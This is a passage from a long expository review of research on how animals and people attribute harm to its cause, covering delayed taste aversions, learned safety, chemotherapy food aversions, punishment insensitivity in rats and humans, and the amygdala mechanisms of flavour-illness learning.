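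Sceptics suggested that there was no real delay between taste and illness, because the taste lingered in the mouth or came back up from the stomach. Nachman tested this in 1970 with drinks that differed in temperature. Rats learned to avoid a hot or cold drink after delayed illness, even though a swallowed drink soon reaches body temperature.

### Few rivals for the blame

In 1971 the psychologist Samuel Revusky proposed that delay weakens learning only because it leaves time for other events that the animal could associate with the harm. Between a lever press and a late shock, a rat sees, hears and does many things, and it can associate any of them with pain. Between a drink and an illness it also sees and hears many things, but it associates illness mainly with tastes and smells, and it may taste nothing else in that time. Selective association would therefore explain how rats can learn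 to avoid a drink when the illness comes hours later.

Revusky tested the theory by adding a second taste that rats could associate with illness. The rats drank saccharin, then either vinegar or water 15 minutes later. They were given lithium, which made them ill, 75 minutes after the saccharin. The vinegar weakened the aversion to saccharin, and stronger vinegar weakened it more.

Kwok and Boakes extended this by giving rats sugar water, then a sour solution of dilute hydrochloric acid as the competitor, and lithium 65 minutes after the sugar. The rats blamed the sugar less when the sour drink came late in the interval, shortly before the illness, so recency still matters among tastes. The sour drink also competed more strongly if the rats drank it in the same chamber as the sugar, and if they had not recently tasted it.

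These experiments show that competition occurs, but not that it accounts for the whole effect of delay. Kalat and Rozin (1973), in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, objected that aversions weaken with longer delays even when rats taste nothing during the delay. Kwok and Boakes reply that weaker competitors may be present, such as sights and smells that remind a rat of food, or the everyday chow that many laboratories leave in the cage. That is possible, but the explanation is hard to refute if someone can always propose another competitor. Domjan made a similar complaint in 1985.

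The newborn pups associated taste selectively with illness when the lithium came immediately, but not when it was delayed by 30 minutes. If a lack of competing tastes were enough for learning over a delay, the pups should have learned as well as adults do. Domjan concludes that selective association is not sufficient for learning over long delays.

Cues do not always compete. Garcia describes rats that fell ill after drinking water that smelled of almond. They did not learn to avoid the smell if the illness was delayed by half an hour. But when the water also had a distinctive taste, they later avoided the smell alone, even if the illness had come two hours late. Hawks that fell ill after eating a black mouse later refused both black and white mice. If the black mouse had also tasted odd, they retreated from the next black mouse on sight and readily ate white ones. A taste can thus strengthen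 an animal's aversion to an accompanying sight or smell, which is the opposite of what a simple theory of competition predicts.

Kwok and Boakes gave rats sugar water, then a sour solution, then lithium. Some of the rats afterwards drank the sour solution repeatedly without harm, until they no longer avoided it. This did not make them warier of the sugar, though it would be expected to if they were reconsidering which drink had made them ill. The sour drink had apparently prevented them from learning much about the sugar in the first place.

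### Learning that a taste is safe

Kalat and Rozin offered another explanation for the effect of delay, which they called learned safety. They assumed that a rat treats any new food as possibly dangerous. If the rat drinks something new and nothing happens, it gradually reclassifies the taste as safe and becomes less likely to blame it for a later illness. On their account, an illness six hours later has little effect because the rat has spent those hours learning that the drink was harmless.

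In their first experiment, rats drank a solution of sugar or of casein hydrolysate, a milk protein, for 20 minutes without harm. Later they drank it again and received lithium half an hour afterwards. They formed weaker aversions than rats for which the taste was new. One harmless drink weakened the later aversion about as much as three or seven did, and the effect was still present three weeks later. Kalat and Rozin had previously found that rats poisoned six hours after drinking sugar water formed no significant aversion to it. If fading memory explained that result, the rats would have to forget the taste within six hours, but the rats in this experiment still recognised a taste after 21 days.

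A supporter of decay could answer that a rat may still recognise a taste after the trace that links it to illness has gone. The second experiment addressed this by giving different groups of rats a new solution half an hour before the lithium, four hours before, or at both times. If the trace fades, the second drink should have renewed it, whereas learned safety depends on how long ago the rat first tasted the solution.

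| When the rats drank | If the trace decays | If the rats learn safety | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour before lithium | Strong aversion | Strong aversion | Strong aversion |
| Four hours before | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| At both times | At least as strong as after half an hour | Weaker than after half an hour | About as weak as after four hours |

Kalat and Rozin ran the experiment four times, twice with the protein solution, once with sugar, and once with salt at shorter intervals. Every time, the rats that drank twice formed a significantly weaker aversion than those that drank only once, half an hour before the lithium. Revusky's theory did not predict this either, since both groups experienced the same things between their last drink and the illness. He could reply that the first drink made the taste familiar and that rats are slow to blame familiar tastes. But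 then he would need to explain how a taste becomes familiar within a few hours, and his explanation would look much like learned safety.

Other laboratories found the same effect of two drinks, and researchers then debated what the rats had learned. After many exposures to a tone or a light, animals are also slow to associate it with shock, apparently because they have learned that it predicts nothing and is not worth attention. Rats might treat a familiar taste in the same way, and by 1977 Kalat himself was writing of "learned noncorrelation". However, Siegel, in *Flavor preexposure and "learned safety"*, found that a single harmless taste of a flavour made rats prefer it and slowed their learning of an aversion to it. The preference lasted over 24 days, and learning only to ignore the flavour would not explain it.

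Decay may still matter at short delays. Deutsch (1978), in *Effects of CS amount on conditioned taste aversion at different CS-US intervals*, gave rats 1 or 10 millilitres of saccharin and then lithium 30 minutes, 3 hours or 9 hours later. A larger drink should leave a stronger trace but also give the rat more experience of the taste being harmless. At 3 and 9 hours, rats that had drunk more formed weaker aversions, as learned safety predicts. At 30 minutes the amount made no significant difference, and in some other studies with short delays a larger drink led to a stronger aversion. Deutsch concluded that both processes operate, with decay dominant at first and learned safety later. Each group had only five rats, but this two-process account fits the evidence better than either process does alone.

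How long the protection lasts is also uncertain. In one of Kwok and Boakes's experiments, rats drank the sour solution on two successive days. If the test began the next day, the solution competed only weakly with the sugar for blame, but ten days later it competed as strongly as if it were new. Kalat and Rozin's rats remembered a single drink for twice as long, but that work measured how hard it is to learn to avoid a familiar taste, while Kwok and Boakes measured how well a familiar taste competes for blame.

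### How far novelty outweighs recency

Rats that drink something new and something familiar before falling ill mostly blame the new drink, even if they had the familiar one more recently. Revusky and Bedarf reported this in 1967, and at least two other studies found the same. Novelty makes a large difference, but it is not essential. Garcia lists aversions to familiar foods in rats, coyotes, hawks and children.

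An illustration shows how large a difference it could make. Suppose that a learner is 50 times likelier to suspect a new food than a familiar one eaten at the same moment, and that suspicion also fades with time:

blame ∝ prior suspicion × 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time between the food and the illness, and h is how long the trace takes to lose half its strength. Prior suspicion is 50 for the new food and 1 for the familiar one, so the learner blames them equally only if the familiar food's trace is 50 times stronger. Since 2 to the power of 5.6 is about 50, the learner must have eaten the familiar food about 5.6 half-lives after the new one.

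If the trace halves every hour, a 50-fold suspicion offsets a gap of about five hours and 40 minutes. Someone who eats a new curry six hours before falling ill and toast one hour before will blame the curry, which scores 50/64, or 0.78, against 0.5 for the toast. If the curry came seven hours before, it scores 0.39 and the toast is blamed. With a half-life of two hours, the toast would have to be eaten more than 11 hours after the curry to be blamed, so a new food would be blamed on almost any ordinary day. With a half-life of ten seconds, the same suspicion would offset a gap of less than a minute, so strong expectations matter most where traces last.

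The illustration simplifies by keeping the prior suspicion fixed at 50, but the rats in Kalat and Rozin's experiments seemed to become less suspicious of a new taste as the hours passed without harm. If suspicion fades in this way, the toast would need a smaller lead.

### Blaming food for nausea caused by drugs

Cancer treatment provides a natural test in people, because many of the drugs cause nausea whatever the patient has eaten. A patient who comes to dislike a food as a result has misattributed the nausea to that food.

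In 1978 the psychologist Ilene Bernstein ran the first experiment on this with children in chemotherapy. *Ilene Bernstein and conditioned taste aversions in humans* (Roitman, 2022) describes the study. Before a treatment that would upset their stomachs, she offered some children Mapletoff, an unusual maple and black walnut ice cream, and gave others a toy to play with. Weeks later she let the children choose between Mapletoff and a toy. Those who had eaten Mapletoff before treatment tended to choose the toy, while those who had only played with a toy were happy to eat the ice cream. A third group, who had eaten Mapletoff before chemotherapy that does not upset the stomach, also ate it eagerly. Months later Bernstein offered Mapletoff alongside a second unusual flavour, Hawaiian Delight. The children who had been ill after Mapletoff avoided it but ate as much ice cream in total as the others,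 so they had not simply lost their appetite for sweets.

*Development of food aversions during illness* (Bernstein, 1994) reports similar results with adults. Like Seligman, the patients form these aversions even though they know what is really making them sick.

Novelty is one of several things that make a food likely to be blamed. Chemotherapy patients also blame ordinary meals. In *The prevalence of conditioned taste aversions in cancer patients receiving chemotherapy*, a thesis that American University posted online in 2023, Degeorge interviewed 100 patients, of whom 42 reported aversions to a total of 103 foods. About half of the aversions had spread to foods with a similar taste, smell or texture. Meat, fish and poultry were among the most common targets. Bernstein surveyed students and also found that protein foods were especially likely to be avoided. Rats that could choose between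 protein and carbohydrate while repeatedly falling ill came to avoid only the protein. She suspects that protein's strong smell is the reason.

Cancer patients seem to link nausea to foods much as in the curry and toast example. *Conditioned food aversions in cancer chemotherapy* (Andresen, 1989) followed 26 adults, some of whom ate a new food before treatment and others a familiar one. When all the foods a patient had eaten before the nausea were familiar, the one eaten closest to its onset was most likely to become associated with it. When one food was new, patients were more likely to associate the nausea with that food, however much earlier they had eaten it. In terms of the formula, recency determines which food is blamed when all are equally suspect, but a large difference in suspicion outweighs recency. The study was small, though, and the group that ate a familiar food showed no conditioning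 overall, so the finding about recency rests on a few people.

If patients tend to blame new foods for their sickness, a doctor can give them a new food before treatment to take the blame, which researchers call a scapegoat food. Bernstein and her colleagues found that chemotherapy did less damage to children's liking for their normal diet if they ate something new, such as the ice cream, beforehand. *Prevention of food aversions in cancer patients during treatment* (Mattes, 1994) tested the idea on 209 patients who were having chemotherapy, radiotherapy or both. Before their first treatments, some of them had a fruit drink, some a piece of halva (a sesame sweet) and some only a smell. Patients who came to dislike the scapegoat formed about 30 per cent fewer aversions to their usual foods than patients who did not come to dislike it or never had one. The drink worked best, probably because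 patients consumed the most of it.

The 30 per cent applies only to patients in whom the decoy worked, so a hospital should not expect the same benefit from giving everyone a decoy. Those patients may also have differed from the rest to begin with, most likely by having worse nausea or forming aversions more easily. Such patients should have formed more aversions to ordinary food, so the true benefit to them could be larger than 30 per cent.

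Rats can blame a food for making them ill even when they don't suddenly feel ill after any particular meal. Bernstein and a colleague implanted rats with pumps that slowly released lithium over eight days. Rats on a new diet ate much less and came to dislike it, while rats on their usual chow were hardly affected. Bernstein found the same effect in rats with growing tumours. After ten days on a new diet, they ate less than healthy rats and strongly disliked the diet, but they ate nearly twice as much when offered another food. The diet did not cause the illness in either experiment, but the rats blamed it because it was new and edible.

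### Error or cheap precaution

Each of these aversions is based on a mistake about what caused the illness. The tendency to form them may still be useful, because giving up a harmless food usually does much less harm than eating a poisonous one again.

Suppose that another bout of poisoning would be 100 times as bad as missing the dish once. The diner should skip the dish if the chance that it is poisonous is more than about one per cent. If the chance is five per cent, the diner is right to skip it even though it is probably harmless. A person can therefore reasonably avoid many harmless foods. It also makes sense to suspect new foods first, because there is good evidence that a food eaten a hundred times without harm is safe.

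However, people don't seem to work this out before they start to dislike a food. Bernstein describes a survey by Pelchat and Rozin of people with food allergies, all of whom had good reason to avoid the food. Those whose allergy caused nausea disliked the taste, while those who got hives or mouth sores avoided the food but still liked the taste and wished they could eat it. This helps explain why knowing that the drugs caused their nausea does not stop cancer patients from finding a food disgusting.

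How much harm the precaution does depends on what else there is to eat. A healthy person who comes to dislike one sauce will hardly notice. Bernstein thinks the danger is greatest for people who are ill for a long time and already like only a few foods, because they may eat less and less instead of finding replacements. She considers it an open question whether this contributes to serious loss of appetite in patients. Her rats with tumours ate significantly more when their diet changed every three days than when they were given a single food they had liked very much at first.

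The precaution also fails when something familiar becomes dangerous. In the dinner with the bad olives, the diner has eaten olives for years without harm, so they blame the new sauce instead. Learned safety is then worse than having no expectations, since a diner who suspected every dish equally would have a one-in-five chance of picking the olives.

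## The view that learners infer which act causes the harm

The diner who blames the sauce could discover the mistake by comparing evenings with and without it. On the causal-inference view, learners compare what happens when they do something with what happens when they don't, and they stop doing it if it makes harm likely enough to outweigh the benefit.

This view makes two predictions that the others do not. A learner who is wrong about which act causes the harm should keep causing it, even while hating the harm. Telling that learner which act causes it should be enough to stop the behaviour.

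### Counting harm with and without the act

An act's contingency, the difference it makes to the probability of harm, can change even if the number of shocks that follow the act stays the same. Suppose a rat presses a lever in 200 out of 1,000 seconds. In every row of this table, a shock comes in 20 of those 200 seconds. Only the number of shocks in the other 800 seconds changes.

| Shocks in 200 seconds with a press | Shocks in 800 seconds without one | Contingency |
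|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.10 − 0 = 0.10 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 |
| 20 | 160 | 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 |

Each row has the same 20 pairings of press and shock, so a rat that relies only on closeness in time should press less in all of them. A rat that makes the comparison should press less in the first two rows, ignore the lever in the third, and press more in the last, where pressing halves the risk.

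The second row uses the same probabilities as the marmoset experiment in *Role of the Perigenual Anterior Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning*, although the outcome there was juice. The researchers divided each session into one-second bins and gave juice in 10 per cent of the bins with a response and 5 per cent of those without. Psychologists call adding outcomes that don't depend on a response contingency degradation, and an animal that works because it knows what its acts achieve should then respond less.

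An experimenter with a complete record can do the sum easily, but a learner first has to decide how long after an act to look for harm. If every press brings a shock five seconds later and the rat considers only the second in which it pressed, the shocks will seem to come when it isn't pressing. A longer window includes the delayed shock, but it also includes shocks that something else caused. So the causal view still needs an assumption about the delay between act and harm.

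Learners also can't use contingency to tell apart acts that always go together. A diner who always eats the sauce and the olives together will find the same contingency for both.

### The same shocks with and without a cause

In the early experiments, pigeons and rats stopped doing things that brought them shocks, but the shocks came right after the act, so timing could explain the result. Gregory, Diefenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, matched the shocks more closely across two levers. Eight mice had access to the levers in turn, for five minutes each, and both levers earned food. Every eighth press on the first lever also brought a half-second shock. The researchers recorded when these shocks came, then gave each mouse the same number at the same times while it had the second lever, whatever it was doing.

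The mice pressed the first lever less than the second, and the difference grew over three days. They pressed the second lever no less than they had on the last day before the shocks. General fear of the chamber can't explain this, because the mice got equal shocks with both levers.

Closeness in time is harder to rule out as an explanation. A shock on the first lever coincided with a press, whereas a shock on the second could come at any time between presses. But the mice had learned to press each lever at least 12 times a minute, so many shocks on the second lever probably came within a few seconds of a press. If a trace of the press lasted that long, the mice should have pressed the second lever somewhat less. The results would still fit a trace that fades in a second or two.

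### Rats that fear the shock and keep pressing

The rats in *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* also had two levers that earned food, this time both available at once. For six days, pressing one lever could set off, at most about once a minute, a ten-second tone or light that ended in a shock. The other lever set off a different signal with no shock. Of the 48 rats, 15 pressed the dangerous lever much less and kept pressing the safe one. The other 33 cut back modestly on both.

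Differences in fear or appetite for reward did not explain why those 33 rats kept pressing, and neither did weaker shocks. The researchers raised the current in steps, from 0.3 to as much as 0.6 milliamperes, for rats that kept pressing, so it increased more for the insensitive rats.

Rats press both levers a little less when shocks come regardless of their behaviour. The insensitive rats did the same, acting as if their presses had nothing to do with the shocks. The researchers also allow that these rats may have known what the lever did but could not hold back. Since these rats stopped pressing during the warning signal about as much as the others did, that problem would have to be specific to that lever. Rats can't report what they believe, so the next step was to try the task on people.

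### Planets and pirates

In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, 135 psychology students played a game in which they traded with two planets by clicking on them. Each trade had a 50 per cent chance of earning 100 points. After six minutes the students learned that there were pirates. From then on, clicking one planet had a 20 per cent chance of bringing up a ship 1.5 seconds later, and six seconds after that the ship took a fifth of the player's points. Clicking the other planet brought up a different, harmless ship just as often.

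The best strategy was to trade only with the safe planet. By the end, 43 players strongly preferred it. The other 92 still clicked about equally on both, and on average they made no significant gain during the attacks. About two-thirds of players were therefore insensitive, which is close to the share of rats, although both figures depend on how the researchers set up the task.

After each three-minute block, players rated how they felt about each part of the game and estimated how often one thing led to another. Both groups disliked losing points equally and knew which ship attacked, but the insensitive players mostly failed to learn which planet it came from. Their beliefs were still consistent. When they estimated how often a planet led to an attack, the answer nearly matched what their other estimates implied:

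p(attack | planet) = p(pirate ship | planet) × p(attack | pirate ship) + p(other ship | planet) × p(attack | other ship)

With correct beliefs and no defence, this gives 0.2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 0.2 for the dangerous planet and 0 for the safe one. A player who knows that only the pirate ship attacks, but wrongly thinks each planet brings up each ship 10 per cent of the time, gets 0.1 for both planets. That player has no reason to prefer either planet, and so looks indifferent to punishment despite reasoning correctly from that belief.

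Players also made a small mistake about rewards. They came to think that the safe planet paid out more often, though both paid equally.

Ignorance about the planets does not explain everything the insensitive players did. On half of the ships' visits, players could spend 50 points on a shield. Sensitive players used it more often against the pirate ship than against the harmless one. Insensitive players used it about equally often against both, even though they could say which ship was dangerous.

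### Telling people the answer

If these players lacked only knowledge, giving it to them should change what they do. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, using the same game in three experiments. After three blocks of attacks, the researchers told every player which planet had been attracting the pirates. Players had to answer questions about this correctly before they could play the last block.

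The researchers sorted players into three groups by their clicks just before and just after this message. Sensitive players had already learned to avoid the dangerous planet. Unaware players avoided it only after the message, and Compulsive players kept trading with it even then. The term "Compulsive" describes only the behaviour, not its cause.

In *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025) ran the game with 267 people aged 18 to 63 in 24 countries and found the same groups.

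| What the experiment varied | Players | Sensitive | Unaware | Compulsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the ship (2023) | 167 | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| How often a click brought a ship (2023) | 143 | 26% | 42% | 32% |
| Frequent small losses or rare large ones (2023) | 94 | 35% | 41% | 23% |
| Frequent small losses or rare large ones (2025) | 267 | 26% | 47% | 27% |

Across the four experiments, 497 of 671 players did not learn from experience to avoid the dangerous planet. The message corrected 317 of them, or 64 per cent. These shares would change with the design of the game, but in every version most players failed to learn from experience.

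In the first experiment, four in five players had not learned by the time they got the message, and a long delay between the click and the ship was not the reason. The ship appeared immediately, 1.5 seconds or 3 seconds after the click, and this made no detectable difference to how well players learned. A prompt signal, then, often isn't enough. The attack itself always came six seconds after the ship, so the experiment does not contradict the much larger effects of delay in rats.

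The players' behaviour may have made the comparison difficult. Before the pirates came, the best way to earn points was to alternate quickly between the planets, and players clicked about 47 times a minute. A player who kept doing this would have clicked on both planets shortly before every attack, and four in five clicks on the dangerous planet brought no ship. They would have needed to stop clicking on one planet for a while to see what the other did.

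Every player got the message, so there is no comparison group to show whether some would have improved in the last block without it. The Unaware group's improvement is weak evidence by itself, since the researchers put people in that group partly because they improved. The results for all players together are more convincing, because preference for the safe planet grew gradually over the first three blocks and then jumped after the message. In the 2025 study, the people who later changed had shown no trend towards the safe planet before the message.

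Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues also found that players were more likely to be Compulsive if a click had rarely brought a ship, even when the rare attacks took four times as many points.

### Why some players carried on

The Compulsive players were following a strategy that they thought was best, rather than clicking out of habit despite knowing better. Zeng and colleagues tested this by asking players after each block how they had divided their clicks and what division would have earned the most points. In all three groups, both answers closely matched what the players had done.

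Their beliefs changed somewhat after the message, but less than the Unaware players' beliefs did. On average they still blamed the safe planet too much, minutes after passing a test on the correct answer. Even when their beliefs and their liking for the planets changed, the strategy they recommended often did not. The mismatch was between their beliefs and their plans, since they clicked as they had planned.

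Some of them may also have seen little reason to change because they were already winning. In the 20 per cent condition of the 2023 experiments, players who turned out to be Compulsive had gained an average of 272 points in the block before the message, while Unaware players had lost 315. But this difference accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation between the groups. Neither study asked players whether they trusted the message, so some may simply not have believed it.

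Zeng and colleagues tested 128 of their players again after six months, and most fell into the same group as before. A player's first result predicted the second better than questionnaires about flexible thinking, habits and drinking did. This suggests a lasting difference between people, but each player also returned to the same condition, with either frequent small losses or rare large ones. The condition affects which group a player falls into, so it probably explains some of the stability.

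A separate team led from Amsterdam found the same three groups in a larger sample. However, *Assessing Punishment Sensitivity with a Novel Conditioned Punishment Task* (Mrkonja, Marchant and colleagues, 2026) found no link between the groups and mental illness or personality. The game reliably produces these groups, but there is little evidence so far that they predict how people respond to punishment elsewhere.

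### What a punishment reveals about the punisher

When another person imposes the punishment, the learner has more to work out than which act brought it on. A parking fine may mean that cars there block ambulances, or only that the town needs money. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, propose that observers judge the act and the punisher together. Observers assume that an authority weighs the cost or benefit to itself, the harm to the person it punishes, and how well the punishment fits the offence. They then reason backwards from the punishment they see:

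p(wrongness, motives | punishment) ∝ p(punishment | wrongness, motives) × p(wrongness, motives)

Suppose that a fair authority punishes 90 per cent of wrong acts and 10 per cent of harmless ones, while a biased authority punishes half of each. An observer sees someone punished once for an unfamiliar act, which the observer had thought was equally likely to be wrong or harmless. If the observer is sure the authority is fair, they should now be 90 per cent sure that the act is wrong. If they are sure the authority is biased, they should stay at 50 per cent. An observer who is certain that the act is harmless, but thinks the authority is equally likely to be fair or biased, should become 83 per cent sure that the authority is biased.

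People's judgements followed this pattern in stories about invented societies, where an authority caught someone doing something unfamiliar, such as "daxing". The 358 participants in the first experiment generally thought worse of an act if the authority punished it. The effect was roughly half as large when they read that the authority did not particularly care about justice as when they read that it did. In another experiment, people inferred more about the act when the punisher was the offender's ally than when it was a competitor, presumably because an ally has less reason to punish without cause.

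Seeing the same punishments did not always bring people's views closer together. In the last experiment, participants read about four people whom the authority harshly punished for daxing. One group at first believed that daxing was wrong and another that it was harmless, and neither knew much about the authority. Afterwards the two groups still differed by 2 points on a seven-point scale about daxing, and they now also differed by 1.7 points on whether the authority cared about justice. A third group, which had been unsure about daxing but trusted the authority, ended up with almost the same views as the group that had believed daxing was wrong.

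These participants read about other people's punishments and had nothing at stake, but the result matters for the causal view because they could all see that daxing led to punishment. Knowing this is enough to avoid the punishment, but not to tell whether the act is wrong. Radkani and colleagues point out that people who accept a norm are likely to follow it even when nobody is likely to catch them. Someone who has learned only that daxing brings punishment has no such reason to avoid it when the authority isn't looking.

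### Does the knowledge cause the avoidance?

In the 2021 game, players' beliefs about which planet led to attacks were enough to classify 85 per cent of players correctly as sensitive or insensitive to punishment. But the players' behaviour could have produced those beliefs, because a player who happens to stay with one planet for a while sees more clearly what it does.

Telling people which act causes the punishment is a better test, because the experimenter changes the belief directly. *Early contingency information enhances human punishment sensitivity when punishment is frequent* tested 195 people, who were told either before or after they had experienced the punishment. Being told early increased avoidance when the chance of punishment was 40 per cent but did relatively little when the chance was 10 per cent. The people who persisted understood how the task worked but didn't use that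 knowledge. Knowing the contingency can therefore cause avoidance, but doesn't always.

What people know and what they do can also differ outside this game. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* reports this mismatch in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder when free rewards weakened the link between act and outcome.

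Habit may matter more in other settings than it did in the planets task, where 18 minutes of clicking left little time for a habit to form. *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* found that rats that kept taking cocaine despite punishment had inflexible habits, while rats that stopped adjusted their behaviour to its consequences. However, habitual responding did not predict which rats would resist punishment, and the study did not settle whether resistant rats were also poor at detecting the contingency between their actions and the punishment.

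Fear may need less knowledge than deliberate avoidance does. *Contingency Awareness and Fear Conditioning* (Li, Menger and colleagues, 2025) describes a "long-standing debate" over whether people must notice that a signal predicts harm before they come to fear it.

Food aversions are the hardest case for the causal view. One illness can be enough to produce an aversion, even though a single dinner gives the diner nothing to compare it with. Cancer patients can come to dislike a food even when they know that the drugs made them sick. In the game, by contrast, telling Unaware players which planet was dangerous changed how much they liked the planets as well as where they clicked. The kind of harm may explain the difference, because people have to understand what points are for to mind losing them, but they don't have to understand anything to find nausea unpleasant. The allergy survey described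 earlier fits this explanation, since people who got hives still liked the food they avoided.

A supporter of the causal view can reply that it was meant to cover only deliberate choices, and that disgust comes from a separate process. This is plausible, but it means the view can't explain all avoidance. It also means that explaining the real cause of the harm won't remove every aversion. A patient who leaves the stew because of how it now tastes isn't mistaken about what caused the nausea, so there is no false belief to correct.

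## Whether the brain keeps a trace of the act or recalls it when harm arrives

When a rat falls ill hours after a sweet drink, its brain has to connect the two. It might keep a fading trace of the drink until the illness comes, or it might let that activity stop and recall the drink when the illness starts. A trace fits the contiguity view, because the most recent event leaves the strongest trace. Recall is more compatible with the other views, because the brain could recall a likely cause instead of a more recent but less likely one.

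Recordings from mice show that the nerve cells responding to a new flavour go quiet after the drink and fire again when the animal becomes ill. This looks like recall, but something must mark those cells in the meantime, and the best candidates are slow chemical traces.

### A new flavour, a wait and an illness

Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, gave mice grape Kool-Aid sweetened with saccharin. The drink was new to some of the mice, while the others had drunk it on each of the previous four days. Thirty minutes later, the researchers injected the mice with either lithium chloride, which made them ill, or harmless salt water. Two days later, the mice chose between Kool-Aid and plain water. Those that had fallen ill after tasting the flavour for the first time avoided it, both then and in tests on the next two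 days. Those that already knew the flavour still preferred it to water, although they had shown the same signs of illness, according to The Transmitter's *‘It must be something I ate’ is hard-wired into the brain*.

Learned safety predicts this result. The two groups had the same drink, the same wait and the same illness, but only one group learned, so a brain region that connects the drink with the illness should behave differently in the two groups.

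To find such regions, Zimmerman and colleagues stained whole brains for FOS, a protein that builds up in nerve cells after they are active. They did this in separate groups of mice after the drink, during the illness and when the mice tasted the flavour again. At all three stages, a network centred on the amygdala, a region associated with fear and learning, was more active in mice given a new flavour than in mice given a familiar one. The familiar flavour mainly activated other regions, most strongly the lateral septum.

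Nerve cells called CGRP neurons, named after a signalling molecule they make, carry the illness signal from the brainstem to the amygdala. In some mice, Zimmerman and colleagues used light to switch on these neurons 30 minutes after the drink, instead of giving lithium. The mice then avoided the flavour if it was new, but not if it was familiar. Blocking the connection from these neurons to the central amygdala during a real illness weakened the aversion but did not abolish it, so this connection cannot be the only route.

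### What the cells did during the wait

Staining captures each brain at a single moment, so it can't show whether the cells that responded to the drink are the ones that respond to the illness. Zimmerman and colleagues considered three possibilities:

| Hypothesis | During the 30-minute wait | When the illness signal comes |
|---|---|---|
| The flavour cells stay active | They keep firing | The signal finds them still firing |
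| The signal reactivates them | They fall quiet | The same cells fire again |
| Other cells join the memory later | They fall quiet | Different cells fire, and later respond to the flavour |

The researchers tested these possibilities by implanting probes in the central amygdala of eight mice and recording from 1,104 neurons, including some small clusters that the probes could not separate. Each mouse drank from two spouts that became available in random order, one with water and one with Kool-Aid, which was new to it. The researchers then moved the mouse to a different chamber so that nothing about the place where it drank could affect the later recordings. After half an hour, they stimulated the CGRP neurons in three-second bursts for 45 minutes.

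The new flavour activated 34 per cent of the neurons, and water activated 11 per cent. In a separate experiment, a familiar flavour activated 17 per cent. Almost all the neurons, including those that had responded to the flavour, became less active once the mice stopped drinking, which counts against the first hypothesis. The stimulation then strongly reactivated the flavour neurons and had little effect on the rest, as the second hypothesis predicts. The flavour neurons' activity rose and fell with each burst of stimulation, which a gradual change in how the mouse felt would not explain.

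Activity across many neurons gave the same result. Zimmerman and colleagues trained a statistical program to tell from the recordings whether a mouse was drinking Kool-Aid, drinking water or doing neither, and the program was wrong in only 4 of 720 cases. When they applied it to the stimulation period, it repeatedly detected the Kool-Aid pattern but rarely the water pattern. Lithium had a similar effect to stimulation in a smaller group of four mice.

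Recency alone does not explain why the signal favoured the flavour over water, because the mice had alternated between water and Kool-Aid until the wait began. But water was a weak comparison, because it has little taste and the mice had drunk it safely all their lives.

Part of the overlap between the neurons that respond to flavour and those that respond to illness could also come from fixed wiring. In a session without drinking, stimulating the CGRP neurons still activated 189 of 821 recorded neurons. If those neurons also tend to respond to new flavours, some of what looks like recall would happen whatever the mouse had drunk. Wiring probably doesn't explain all of the overlap, because in the staining experiments the same illness activated more of the amygdala after a new flavour than after a familiar one. The recordings of the familiar flavour can't test this, because those mice did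 not fall ill.

### From reactivation to aversion

The next day the mice drank the flavour again, and Zimmerman and colleagues compared each neuron's response before and after the stimulation. The flavour neurons that the illness signal had activated most strongly now responded more to the flavour, while the other flavour neurons changed little. Neurons that had not originally preferred the flavour showed no such pattern, which is evidence against the third hypothesis. When mice drank a new flavour and stayed well, the neurons that preferred it responded less within two days, and activity in the amygdala came to resemble its activity for water.

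This is good evidence that reactivation accompanies learning, but it doesn't yet show that reactivation causes learning. Destroying the CGRP neurons removed the selective reactivation and impaired the aversion, but it also removed much of the illness signal, which an animal would need to learn the aversion under any of the three hypotheses. A more direct test would be to leave the illness signal intact and silence only the flavour neurons while it lasts. The Transmitter reported in 2025 that Zimmerman's team was working on the causal question.

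The connection could also form outside the central amygdala. *A midbrain circuit for high-fat-food induced conditioned taste aversion* (2026) describes the circuitry as incompletely understood and lists several other regions where taste and illness signals meet, including the insular cortex, which processes taste.

### A chemical trace that outlasts the firing

Timothy Behrens, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the research, told The Transmitter that if the flavour neurons stop firing, something else must link them to the illness signal half an hour later. Zimmerman's team suspects that drinking leaves a chemical tag in the neurons that makes them easier to excite.

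One candidate for the trace is protein kinase A (PKA), an enzyme that can set off longer-lasting changes in a neuron. Zimmerman and colleagues measured its activity in the central amygdala of 13 mice over four days. It rose sharply when the mice drank a new flavour and hardly at all when they drank a familiar one. They propose PKA as a "biochemical eligibility trace", but each rise lasted only tens of seconds. The changes PKA sets off presumably last much longer, though they did not measure those changes across the half-hour wait. Earlier studies found that PKA in the amygdala matters for taste aversions, but it could help store the memory after the illness rather than bridge the delay.

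In *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026) identified another candidate, the signalling chemical acetylcholine. A group of brainstem neurons that overlaps with the CGRP neurons releases acetylcholine into the central amygdala when a mouse drinks something new, and again when the mouse feels ill. In slices of mouse brain, acetylcholine made amygdala neurons respond more strongly to glutamate, the brain's main excitatory signal, for long enough to fit this kind of learning. Reducing or controlling its release in living mice showed that it helps them form the aversion. Without acetylcholine, the amygdala lacked key changes that normally accompany such learning.

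This is stronger causal evidence than we have for PKA as a trace. But acetylcholine excited neurons widely across the central amygdala, so by itself it probably can't mark which flavour the mouse drank. It may work by prolonging the drink's effect on neurons that were already firing.

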